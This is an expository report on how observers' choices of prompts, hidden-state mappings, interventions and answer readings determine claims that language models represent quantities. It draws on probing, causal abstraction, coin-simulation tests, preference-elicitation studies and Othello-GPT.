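# Whether language models represent a given quantity, and how the answer depends on the observer's mapping

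## What it means to say that a language model represents a quantity

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. Researchers often explain what such a model does by saying that it represents something, such as the grammatical number of a noun or the truth of a sentence. This kind of statement connects long lists of numbers inside the network to a quantity that a person can name. The numbers come without labels, so somebody has to supply the connection. In this report, the observer is the person, team or program that supplies it, the target variable is the named quantity, and the mapping is the rule that connects the numbers to the target variable.

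*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses the prompt "The sum of 27 and 64 is", which a competent model completes with 91. A child working on paper adds 7 and 4, writes down 1, carries 1, and adds it to 2 and 6. The correct answer does not settle whether the model does anything similar and represents the carried 1. There are only 8,100 ways to add two numbers between 10 and 99, and a stored table of the answers would also produce 91, with no carry in it. Yetman (2025) points out in *Representation in large language models* that such a table can reproduce any finite function that a more structured process can compute. Whether the model represents the carry therefore depends on what happens between the prompt and the answer.

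The answer also depends on what "represent" means. In machine learning, the word is sometimes used so loosely that any internal state of a network counts as a representation. In that sense, the answer is yes and not very interesting. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, distinguishes this from a stricter sense that ties representation to explanation. In the stricter sense, if a model represents the carry in an addition, it would have got the sum wrong without that representation. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, make much the same distinction and add that a correlation between a state and a quantity is not enough for the stricter sense.

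### What an observer can read and change

At each layer, a language model computes a vector for each token (a word or piece of a word). This vector, called the hidden state, typically contains hundreds or thousands of numbers. Harding divides the network into an upstream part, which computes the hidden state from the prompt, and a downstream part, which computes the output from the hidden state. The observer can know both functions exactly and still not know how they relate to carrying.

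A probe is a small function that the observer trains to predict the target variable from hidden states. For the carry, the observer collects hidden states from many sums, labels each state 1 if the ones digits add up to ten or more and 0 otherwise, trains the probe on some of the states and tests it on the rest. A probe that does well shows that the hidden states contain enough information to work out the carry, but not that the model works it out, since any state that preserves both ones digits contains that information. The survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) accordingly treats what follows from a probe's success as much less obvious than the success itself.

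The observer needs a causal model to ask what the language model does with the information. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a function that determines its value from the values of others. The school method of addition is a small example, with the four digits as inputs. The carry is 1 if the ones digits sum to ten or more, and 0 otherwise. The last digit of the answer is the last digit of that sum, and the rest of the answer is the sum of the tens digits plus the carry. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses a similar causal model for addition. The network is also a causal model, with the numbers in its hidden states as variables and its layers as functions.

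An intervention sets a variable to a fixed value, overriding the function that normally computes it, and lets the rest of the computation run as usual. If the carry in 27 + 64 is set to 0, the school method gives 81 instead of 91. An interchange intervention takes the fixed value from a different input. The sum 18 + 11 needs no carry, so putting its carry into 27 + 64 also gives 81. To do the same on a network, the observer runs both prompts, copies part of the hidden state from the 18 + 11 run over the corresponding part in the 27 + 64 run, and lets the later layers finish. If that part holds the carry, the network should now answer 81. Experiments are needed to determine whether a network does this, and how.

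### The observer's four choices

This leaves open which part of the hidden state to copy, along with much else. *Heads or Tails* (Simmons, 2025) specifies some of these details by formally defining an observer. The observer has a causal model of the thing in question, with probabilities for its situations and for interventions on it; probabilities for the prompts that would convey each situation to the language model; and a function that maps the model's outputs back to states of the thing. This observer sees only inputs and outputs. An observer who also reads hidden states has one more choice to make, for a total of four.

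One choice the observer makes is which prompts stand for which situations. "The sum of 27 and 64 is" and "27+64=" stand for the same sum, though a model may process them differently. The range of prompts can matter more than the wording. If every prompt adds a number in the twenties to a number in the sixties, the tens digit of the answer is 9 when there is a carry and 8 when there is not. On these prompts, neither a probe nor an interchange intervention can distinguish a state that holds the tens digit of the answer from one that holds the carry. Telling them apart requires sums with other tens digits.

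The observer also decides which states stand for which values, which means picking a layer, a token position and some part of the vector. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, call the formal version of this an alignment. It assigns to each variable of the simple model a group of variables in the network, together with a function from the group's values to the simple variable's values, and leaves the remaining network variables unassigned. Groups of single neurons are often too crude for a trained network, where information about one thing tends to be spread over many neurons. Observers therefore often first re-express the hidden state in new coordinates, using an invertible function called an alignment map, and take one or a few of the new coordinates to be the carry. They also choose which invertible functions to allow.

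The observer must also decide which interventions count as changing the variable. The observer might overwrite a coordinate with its value from 18 + 11, or erase whatever a probe can read. Either intervention may also change a second property that the observer doesn't report, because the same coordinates might hold, say, the rough size of the numbers. Harding therefore requires that an intervention leave the predictions of probes for other properties roughly unchanged. She grants that nobody can train a probe for every other property, so in practice the observer controls for a finite list.

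Finally, the observer decides which outputs count as which answers. The network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The observer may check whether the most probable token is 81, or measure how much the probability of 81 has risen relative to that of 91. If an intervention raises the probability of 81 from one in a thousand to one in ten while 91 remains the most probable token, it fails the first test but shows a large effect on the second.

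### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a relation between a detailed causal model and a simpler one. It holds when intervening on the detailed model and then translating the result gives the same thing as translating the intervention and then carrying it out on the simpler model. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write this as

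τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

where

- L is the low-level causal model, here the network, and H is the high-level one, here the school method;
- i is an intervention on the network, and L_i is the network with that intervention in place;
- Run computes the value of every variable in a model, working forward from the inputs;
- τ (tau) translates a complete set of values in the network into a complete set of values in the school method;
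- ω (omega) translates an intervention on the network into an intervention on the school method, so H_ω(i) is the school method with the translated intervention in place.

The equation must hold for every intervention that ω translates. Let i feed in the prompt for 27 + 64 and overwrite the chosen part of the hidden state with its value from the prompt for 18 + 11. (Feeding in a prompt counts as an intervention on the input variables.) On the left, the network runs under i and τ translates the result, including the answer. On the right, ω turns i into "add 27 and 64 with the carry set to 0", and the school method returns 81. The equation holds for this i if the left side also gives 81 and the other translated values agree.

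All four choices are part of τ and ω. The prompts and interventions that the observer allows determine which inputs ω takes and what it maps them to, while τ includes how the observer reads hidden states and outputs. Someone has to specify both translations before the equation can test them. Geiger and colleagues therefore define what it means for a system to implement an algorithm only relative to a class of permitted translations, and they warn that looser limits on the mapping may allow too many claims about representation.

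Exact agreement is a demanding standard for a trained network, so researchers often use interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) instead. IIA is the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out that IIA compares only final outputs, so it does not check whether anything between the carry and the answer matches the algorithm.

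### Three criteria for representation

Causal abstraction says when a network implements an algorithm. To get from there to representation, one needs some account of what a representation is. Philosophers have several competing theories of how states get their content, and Harding instead collects conditions that many of those theories share. As Geiger and colleagues summarise them, an internal state R represents a property P, in the context of a task, when

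1. R bears information about P (information);
2. the system uses that information to perform the task (use);
3. it is possible for R to misrepresent P (misrepresentation).

The amount of information depends on the choice of prompts and states. Harding measures it as mutual information, the uncertainty about the carry minus the uncertainty that remains once the hidden state is known. If the ones digits are random, 45 of the 100 possible pairs produce a carry, so the initial uncertainty is about 0.99 bits. An average probe loss of 0.1 bits then shows that the hidden states contain at least 0.89 bits of information about the carry. If none of the sums in the prompts needs a carry, there is no uncertainty to remove, so the states contain no information about it. Harding also stresses that a single hidden state is informative only relative to a way of decoding it, which for the observer is the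 probe.

To test whether the model uses information about the carry, the observer has to make the other two choices. One is an intervention that removes this information and leaves everything else in place, and the other is a measure of whether the answers get worse. The intervention is hard to choose because nobody knows how the downstream layers decode the carry, or whether they do. Harding uses probes as stand-ins for the downstream layers and requires the intervention to reduce what every successful and plausible probe can read. She leaves open which probes are plausible.

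Misrepresentation depends on all four choices, and most heavily on the first, because a state can be wrong about a prompt only if the prompt has a right value. Suppose a model answers 81 to the sum of 27 and 64. An observer reads "no carry" from the hidden state and changes it to "carry", and the answer becomes 91. By Harding's test, the state misrepresented the sum. But a second observer could define a variable that equals the carry on every sum except this one, where it equals 0. The network fits an algorithm that uses this variable better, and under that mapping the state was correct. Geiger and colleagues raise this problem and suggest that the simpler algorithm, with the ordinary carry, may still explain and predict more, even though it fits less exactly. That seems right, but then the third criterion works only for an observer who already has grounds for preferring some mappings to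 others.

Yetman would drop the third criterion. A map of Toronto that is right about the highways and wrong about everything else still works for a driver who stays on the highways, so accuracy and error in a representation do not by themselves explain success and failure. This is a fair objection to using misrepresentation to explain mistakes, but a more modest reason to keep the criterion is that an observer who lets nothing count as an error has only renamed the state. Yetman also objects that Harding's criteria apply to one task at a time, whereas a map of Toronto should help explain trips between any two points in the city.

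### Stable attributions

The second complaint comes close to what people usually want from a claim of representation. Such a claim can be called a stable attribution if it holds in new contexts and under every mapping that a researcher could reasonably have chosen beforehand. "Beforehand" excludes mappings found by trying one after another until something worked. "Reasonably" excludes variables like the odd carry above, though without a sharp boundary. Harding's demand about every plausible probe already applies this kind of requirement to the choice of states, and a stable attribution extends it to prompts, interventions and outputs. For the carry, new contexts might include three-digit sums or prices on a shopping list. A reading that works for "The sum of 27 and 64 is" but fails for "27+64=" may be useful for controlling the model in the first format, but it is weak evidence that the model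 represents carrying.

Claims that a language model tracks the truth of a sentence, holds a belief or registers what a user intends rest on the same kind of mapping as claims that it represents the carry in addition. More people have a use for these claims, and would like to act on them, for example by flagging a model when it asserts something it internally marks as false. The mapping is also harder to check. Arithmetic determines the correct carry for every prompt, but an observer looking for truth has to choose the sentences and label them. If the true sentences in the set are also the ones most people would agree with, a probe for truth may actually detect common opinion, just as a probe for the carry may detect the tens digit.

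*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) responds with stricter criteria than Harding's. It keeps her first two, which it calls accuracy and use, and treats misrepresentation as redundant. It then adds coherence (roughly, the values read from logically related sentences should fit together) and uniformity (the same reading should work across subject matters). Uniformity in effect requires the reading to work in new contexts. When the quantity is a user's intent, even the labels are in doubt, since two people can type the same request for different reasons. A monitor that raises an alarm when its reading of intent crosses some threshold depends on how its designers labelled those cases and on the other three choices.

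## Mapping prompts and answers to a variable

An observer who never looks at hidden states still has to choose prompts, decide what each answer means, and decide which interventions to consider. Simmons works through these choices in a case small enough to do by hand, where the observer wants a language model to behave like a fair coin. The language model simulates a coin for an observer if the observer's causal model of the coin is a causal abstraction of the language model. Researchers disagree about whether language models simulate people, and Simmons wanted a precise way to state such disagreements.

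### A fair coin

The observer's model of the coin has two variables. S is the state of the coin before the toss, either heads-causing or tails-causing, and X is the side on which the coin lands. The coin always lands on the side that its state causes. The outcome is uncertain only because people toss coins in ways that hide S, so the observer gives each state a probability of 1/2.

This observer can think of three prompts, "flip a coin", "toss a coin" and "simulate a coin", and uses each of them a third of the time, whichever state the coin is in. To read the answers, the observer uses a token map τ, which here translates only outputs:

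τ: "Heads" → H, "Tails" → T

The simulation succeeds if two distributions over X match. The coin model supplies one of them, with a probability of 1/2 for each side. To get the other, the observer draws a prompt, runs the language model on it and translates the answer with τ. Simmons also defines an approximate version, in which the distance between the distributions only has to be smaller than some tolerance. The numerical examples use the total variation distance,

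d(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

where the sum runs over the outcomes x. With two outcomes, this is just the difference between the two probabilities of heads.

Suppose the language model gives "Heads" a probability of 0.51 and "Tails" a probability of 0.49 after each of the three prompts. Greedy sampling always picks the most probable token, so the model answers "Heads" every time, and its distance from the fair coin is ½(|1 − 0.5| + |0 − 0.5|) = 0.5. This is the largest distance possible for a model that answers only "Heads" or "Tails". Top-2 sampling picks one of the two most probable tokens at random, in proportion to their probabilities, so the distance is only 0.01. (Simmons measured 0.0106 in a test with random draws.) With a tolerance of 0.05, the same network with the same probabilities fails under greedy sampling and passes under top-2 sampling, so the observer has to say whether the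 sampling rule is part of what is being tested. A network that gives "Heads" 0.9 and "Tails" 0.1 fails under both rules, since its distance is 0.4 even with top-2 sampling.

A simulation can also fail because of the observer's map. Suppose another model answers "H" half the time and "T" the other half. The simulation fails under τ because τ maps neither answer to a side of the coin. Simmons then defines a wider map τ′, which keeps the two entries of τ and adds "H" → H and "T" → T. The same model passes under τ′, with a distance of 0. The wider map is better, and a sensible observer could have written it down before seeing any answers. A pass would mean little if the observer had kept adding entries until the frequencies came out even, because almost any varied set of answers can be split into two halves.

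### What a matching distribution leaves open

The definitions also have two consequences that Simmons does not derive. The first is that the test cannot determine what the tokens mean. Let a swapped map send "Heads" to T and "Tails" to H, and let q be the probability that the model answers "Heads" (it otherwise answers "Tails"). Under τ, the distance from the fair coin is |q − ½|. Under the swapped map, the probability of heads is 1 − q, so the distance is |(1 − q) − ½|, which also equals |q − ½|. The model therefore passes under both maps or under neither, whatever the tolerance. The good reasons to read "Heads" as heads come from how English speakers use the word.

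This symmetry depends on the coin being fair. If the coin landed on heads 70% of the time, a model that matched it exactly under τ would be at a distance of 0.4 from the coin under the swapped map. The problem is worse with a fair die, because a model that matches the die passes under all 720 ways of assigning six answers to six faces.

The other consequence is that a simulation that is perfect without interventions can fail with them. Suppose someone places the coin by hand so that S is heads-causing. The coin model now gives heads with probability 1. But the observer uses the same three prompts for both states, so the language model receives the same inputs as before and still answers "Heads" with probability 1/2. The distance is 0.5, as bad as with greedy sampling. Simmons includes this intervention in the coin model but assumes, to keep the example short, that the observer never intervenes,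 and the simulation succeeds only under that assumption.

An observer could fix the failure, because Simmons's definition lets the choice of prompt depend on the intervention. For a coin forced to heads, the prompt might state that the coin is lying heads up and ask which side is showing. The observer would still have to check each intervention separately, because forcing heads in half of the trials and tails in the other half and pooling the answers gives 1/2 on both sides even with the old prompts.

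Pooling can hide differences between prompts in the same way. A model that always answers "Heads" to "flip a coin", always answers "Tails" to "toss a coin" and splits evenly on "simulate a coin" passes the test exactly. But an observer who only writes "flip a coin" would measure a distance of 0.5.

### Equivalent prompts on real models

Real models can fail this test completely. *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (2024) reports that Llama-3 answered heads in all 660 flips at temperatures from 0 to 1, where higher temperatures make sampling more random. Its distance from a fair coin was 0.5, even at temperatures above 0.

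The wording of the prompt also affects the result. Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping Against All Odds*, asked four models to output a 1 with some stated probability and a 0 otherwise. They tried 101 probabilities from 0 to 1, with 100 samples for each, and described every distribution in four equivalent ways. When the prompt stated only the probability of a 1, the average distance between Llama-3.1's samples and the target was about 0.25. With the best phrasing, which stated the probabilities of both outcomes, it was about 0.12. But for DeepSeekV3, stating only the probability of a 1 worked best. So an observer cannot assume that the best phrasing for one model is the best for another.

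More recent models have similar trouble. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) told three Gemini models to inspect one of four servers, choosing each with equal probability, and repeated the request 1,024 times. An attacker who targeted the least protected server would have succeeded 75% of the time if the choices were uniform, but between 96.6% and 99.9% of the time against the Gemini models. The order of the options also affected which ones models chose. When asked to pick at random from left, right, up, down and fire, models favoured "up", but when the list began with "up" and "down", they favoured "left" and "right".

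These results don't rule out simulation under another mapping. Gu and colleagues found that frontier models can turn a random seed in the prompt into a sample from the target distribution. Xiao and colleagues gave the model a randomly drawn 0 or 1 and asked it to accept or reject the draw by a standard statistical rule, which cut Llama-3.1's average distance across the four phrasings from about 0.20 to 0.06. In both methods, some of the randomness comes from outside the model, so the observer has to decide whether the model or the whole setup simulates the coin.

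### Reading the answer

Simmons's τ uses a single token, and researchers often do the same with real models. They ask a multiple-choice question and take the model's choice to be whichever letter is most probable as the first token of its answer. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared this letter with the answer the model went on to write. They asked six models 414 opinion-survey questions, ten times each with the options in different orders, and trained a classifier to classify the written answers. The most probable letter disagreed with the written answer in 66.2% of cases for Llama2-7b and 13.3% for the larger Llama2-70b.

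Refusals explain part of the disagreement. A model that declines to give an opinion still assigns some probability to each letter, so the first-token reading can indicate an opinion when the written answer contains none. Patterns in the prompt also affected the first token. When the prompt contained a sample answer "C", the first-token reading for Llama2-70b was "C" about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the prompt had only an instruction to start with a letter. The written answers were spread more evenly. These models are old, and the mismatch was smaller in larger models, but better models cannot remove every problem of this kind. For example, Gu and colleagues point out that "move left" and "move right" begin with the same token, so the first token cannot distinguish them.

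A reading that is too strict can also make a stable model look unstable. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave models the same test questions in 12 prompt templates. When they scored a science test by the probabilities of the answer options, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When they instead had another language model judge whether the written answer meant the same as the correct one, the standard deviation fell to 0.005. The ranking of the four open models also became more consistent, with the average rank correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92. The two scoring methods show the difference between τ and τ′ on real models. The results are good evidence against the claim that rewording makes models erratic, at least for average scores on questions with right answers.

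A mapping can be good enough for estimating a model's average and still be unreliable for any particular answer. Human annotators checked Gemma-2's answers to 50 difficult science questions and found that the model was right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12 on only 52% of the questions. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports that, in a test where one of three options was "unknown", using a single fixed order of options misstated the overall rate of "unknown" answers by only 0.21 percentage points. But on 7.8% of the questions, changing only the order of the options changed whether the model answered or abstained.

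The choice of answer scale can reverse a model's verdict. In a test from *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), three models judged the statement that business model A is better than business model B. Each model judged it 20 times in each of three formats: a yes/no question, a five-point scale and a probability. GPT-4o-mini answered "No" almost every time in the yes/no format but leaned towards yes in the other two. The reasoning model o4-mini was fairly consistent.

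### Opinions and preferences

Opinion questions have no correct answer against which to check a reading. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, put 180 survey questions to five models and compared the models' answers with those of people in 15 countries. They reversed the order of the options and switched between asking for an option's number and its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted the models' answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries. Shifts that large could change which country a model seems to resemble.

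Other choices that seem neutral can also change a model's answers. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) reports that when three models had to explain their view on affordable housing before choosing an answer, their choices matched their direct answers only 79.4%, 70.3% and 64.7% of the time. In *Measuring the Machine* (2026), writing "God" with or without a capital letter sometimes changed the distribution of answers. To address this, the study averaged over 6 to 20 paraphrases of each question, which made the results steadier. But, as with the three coin prompts, an average can hide that the model treats the paraphrases differently.

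Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, make the main case that models have stable preferences. They asked models which of two outcomes they would prefer, with "A" and "B" as the only permitted answers, and drew the pairs from a list of 500 outcomes. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, with a mean μ and a variance σ², so that the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

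where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the choices went in circles, no set of utilities would fit them well. In fact the fit improved with model size, and in the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini also correlated strongly across seven languages, different wordings, typing errors and different option labels. One of the study's best-known results is that GPT-4o appears to value human lives differently depending on nationality.

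Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison of nationalities with GPT-4o on two scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, they also found a hierarchy of countries. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, GPT-4o chose the midpoint for every pair, so all 11 countries came out equal. They conclude that the hierarchy may result from the forced choice. The robustness checks by Mazeika and colleagues don't test this possibility, since they changed the wording, labels and context but kept the choice between two options.

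Still, the neutral answers don't prove that GPT-4o is indifferent. Mazeika and colleagues noticed that models with no clear preference often pick "A" (or "B") whichever outcome it stands for. They interpret this as a way to express indifference when there is no neutral option, and they count it as a tie by averaging over both orders. If they are right, GPT-4o could have expressed indifference about nationality this way in the forced choice, but it did not. It may choose the neutral midpoint because training encourages that answer to such questions. A more modest conclusion is that the two scales measure different variables, since someone can rate two options as equally good and still choose the same one every time.

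In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) found that whether models appear to act on the values they state depends on the answer format. They ranked 16 values for each of 24 models in two ways, by asking directly which of two values matters more and by having the model choose between actions in dilemmas. When both tests forced a choice, the two rankings for Llama-3.1-405B had a correlation of about 0.2. When the direct questions also allowed "equal" and "depends", and the researchers dropped those answers from the ranking, the correlation rose to about 0.7. When the dilemmas allowed such answers too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because so few decisive answers remained.

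A model that appears to prefer one option may only favour the word used to express it. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) reports that, when asked whether using a tool would be wise, nearly all of 16 models were cautious, meaning they needed relatively strong evidence to answer "Yes". Five rewordings, such as whether the tool was appropriate, gave the same result for 15 or all 16 models. But a model that favours the word "No" would produce the same pattern. The test therefore included reversed questions, such as whether using the tool would be a mistake, to which a cautious model should answer "Yes". Seven models remained cautious under all three reversed wordings, while four became incautious under all three. For those four, agreement across the original rewordings was weak evidence of caution, because "No" was the cautious answer in all of them.

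There is also evidence that models do not answer questions about values and preferences at random. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) tested models on 8,000 questions and found them relatively consistent across paraphrases, translations, and multiple-choice and open-ended answers, though less so on controversial topics such as euthanasia. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (Blumer, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found strong and reproducible preferences even among answers with no clear winner, such as a preference for words of a certain length or sound.

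A consistent pattern of choices is not necessarily a preference. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to the choices of seven newer models, and these utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then gave the models writing tasks and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the text won a competition. Texts written for an outcome the model ranked highly beat texts written for a low-ranked one only 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, since texts written after an explicit appeal to make an effort won 76.8% of their comparisons. The fitted utilities summarize well how these models answer one kind of question, but they do not seem to measure something that motivates the models in general.

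### When answers ought to change

An observer also has to check that answers change when the situation does, as with the coin forced to heads. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) did this with moral judgements in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*. They took 30 short descriptions of good and bad acts and changed a few words in each to alter its meaning. For example, cutting off an elder's beard to "shame" him became cutting it off to "shave" him. The 374 human participants each rated either the original or the altered acts on a scale from −4 to 4, and four models rated both.

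The models' ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.97 to 0.99 on the original acts, but at only 0.46 to 0.64 on the altered acts. Changing the words moved the average human rating by 2.20 points but GPT-4o-mini's by only 0.42. For the beard, the human rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's rose only from −3.90 to −3.82. Even the ratings from Centaur, a model trained on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments, moved by only 1.25 points on average. Schröder and colleagues conclude that language models do not simulate human psychology and that researchers should not use them in place of participants.

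The experiment is a good test of simulation, but the contrast between the two sets of acts is less dramatic than it looks. People rated every original act as either clearly good or clearly bad, so a model could get a very high correlation just by sorting the acts into two groups. The four models are also old, and current ones may do better. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025), a guide to using such simulations in research, cites successes in reproducing cultural differences in personality and human-like errors in cognitive tasks, but warns that models often show less diversity than people do. In Simmons's terms, both sides can be right, because a model may simulate people for an observer who asks familiar questions and fail for one who alters them.

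A more recent failure does not seem to depend on the answer format. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compares personas played by GPT-6-sol with the results of human surveys. When the personas had to choose between two positions, their support for a position differed from the population's by an average of 29 percentage points. The human respondents had instead ranked their choices from five to nine options. When the personas were given those original options, the gap was 31 points, and with the options in random order it was 33.

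## Reading a variable from hidden states

An observer with access to a network's hidden states can look for a variable before the model answers, usually with a probe. For the carry, let h be the hidden state from one of the training sums and y its label, 1 for a carry and 0 for none. A linear probe has a weight for each number in the hidden state, collected in a vector w, and a constant b. It turns a hidden state into a probability of a carry,

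p = σ(w·h + b)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w and b, but not the language model, to minimise the cross-entropy loss

L = −(1/N) Σ [y log₂ p + (1 − y) log₂(1 − p)]

summed over the N training examples. The loss is 0 if the probe gives every correct label a probability of 1, and it grows quickly when the probe is confident and wrong. For a variable with more than two values, such as a digit, the probe has one weight vector per value.

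The probe takes the hidden state at one layer and one token position as input, and the position limits what information is available. The model processes "The sum of 27 and 64 is" from left to right, so the hidden state at "27" cannot depend on the 64. The observer also chooses a family of probes, usually linear ones or small neural networks with one or two hidden layers, and decides how to code the target variable. For example, the observer could train the probe to predict the carry as a yes-or-no label, or to predict the total of the ones digits, from 0 to 18, and work out the carry from that.

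### What accuracy leaves open

Suppose a probe for the carry scores 75% at the position of the first number. The model has not reached the second number, so the hidden state there cannot represent the carry. But if the first number ends in the digit a, the sum needs a carry with probability a/10. A probe that predicts a carry whenever a is 5 or more is right 75% of the time on average, while always predicting "no carry" would score only 55%.

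A perfect score at the end of the prompt is hardly more conclusive. Suppose the hidden state there stores the two ones digits, a and b, as amounts along two separate directions, and nothing else about their sum. A linear probe can weight both directions equally and predict a carry whenever a + b exceeds 9.5. The probe would always be correct, but it would be doing the addition itself.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, gave a general version of this argument. Let S be a sentence, R the hidden states that a model computes from it, and T some property of the sentence. Then

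I(T; S) ≥ I(T; R) ≥ I(T; S)

where I is mutual information. The first step holds because the model computes R from S, and processing cannot add information. The second holds if no two sentences produce the same hidden states, because then one can recover S from R. The two quantities must therefore be equal, which means that the hidden states contain exactly as much information about T as the sentence does. A powerful enough probe with enough data can recover anything that the input determines, so its success would reveal something about language and nothing about the model.

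Pimentel and colleagues concluded, unusually, that researchers who want to measure information should use the best probe they can train, however complex, and compare the result with a baseline. They tested the early language model BERT in eleven languages against fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every context. In English, a word's part of speech has about 3.61 bits of uncertainty. The best probe left 0.23 bits with BERT and 0.39 bits with fastText, so context removed only 0.16 bits more. In six of the languages, BERT did no better than fastText. Perfect probes would not give this result, since BERT's vectors also determine the word, so the shortfall must come from training real probes on limited data. Representations differ in how easily a probe can extract the information, and Pimentel and colleagues recommended studying this ease of extraction, though they did not define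 it.

### Control labels and code lengths

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tries to separate what a probe learns in its own training from what the model already represents. It gives every word in the vocabulary a random label and trains a second probe to predict these labels. Because the labels are random, the second probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label. The paper defines selectivity as the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the random ones.

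"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" compares how well probes predict real part-of-speech tags and tags assigned to words at random, which a probe can only memorise. The difference in accuracy is the probe's selectivity. On the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. It was only a tenth of a point more accurate on the real tags, but it could memorise far more of the random ones. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer was slightly more accurate than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4).

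Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured how much effort a probe needs. They imagined that Alice and Bob both have the hidden states but only Alice has the labels, and asked how many bits she must send so that Bob can reconstruct them. In one version, she sends the labels in blocks. Both of them train the same probe on the blocks sent so far and use it to compress the next one, so the total length is

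t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(next block | probe trained on earlier blocks)

where t₁ is the size of the first block and K is the number of possible labels. A probe that learns from few examples gives a short code. On the first layer of ELMo, the real tags needed 96 kilobits and the control labels 515, although the accuracies were 97.5% and 91.9%. The method also worked where accuracy was misleading. On ELMo's lowest layer, which has no information about context, the probe scored higher on the random labels than on the real ones (96.3% against 93.7%), but the real ones still had the shorter code.

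Researchers still use control labels, and now often design them to rule out a particular shortcut. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) uses selectivity to measure what a linear probe can read. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only the state's position. One of the controls therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The paper measures performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control,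 by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. The probe that adds the ones digits shows that high selectivity is not enough. A control task for the carry might give each of the 100 pairs of ones digits a random label. A linear probe given only the two amounts a and b could not learn those labels, so its selectivity would be high even though it computes the carry itself. Measuring code length would not expose it either, because "add the digits and compare with 9.5" is a short rule. Both methods are good at catching probes that memorise, but they can miss a probe that computes something simple that the model never computes.

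### Othello

How the target variable is coded can matter as much as how powerful the probe is. The best-known example comes from Othello, a board game in which a player turns over the opponent's discs that lie between two of their own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input was only the moves, not the board. Its most probable next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. When they removed from the training data every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, the error rate was still only 0.02%, so the model had not simply memorised games.

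Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The best linear probe misclassified 20.4% of squares, a small improvement over the 26.7% achieved at best on a network with random weights. Probes with one hidden layer had an error rate of 1.7% in the best layer, compared with 25.4% on the random network. They concluded that the model represents the board in an essentially non-linear way.

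In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg used the same network but labelled each square as mine, yours or empty, relative to the player whose turn it was. In the best layer, a linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy with these labels, compared with 75.0% for black and white labels. A non-linear probe reached 98.7% with the black and white labels. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) separately found the same linear code, with 99.5% accuracy in the later layers.

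For an occupied square, let s be +1 if the disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let m be +1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. The colour is then s × m, where +1 means black. A linear probe can read s directly but cannot multiply it by m, and because m alternates from move to move, s alone gives no information about colour. A probe with a hidden layer can do the multiplication, which explains the difference. This also explains the 75%. About half the squares are empty over the course of a game, and Li and colleagues note that whether a square is occupied is a linear function of the moves. A probe that got every empty square right and guessed the colour of the rest would therefore score about 75%. Even a random network preserves much of the information about which squares have been played, which is probably why its score was not much lower.

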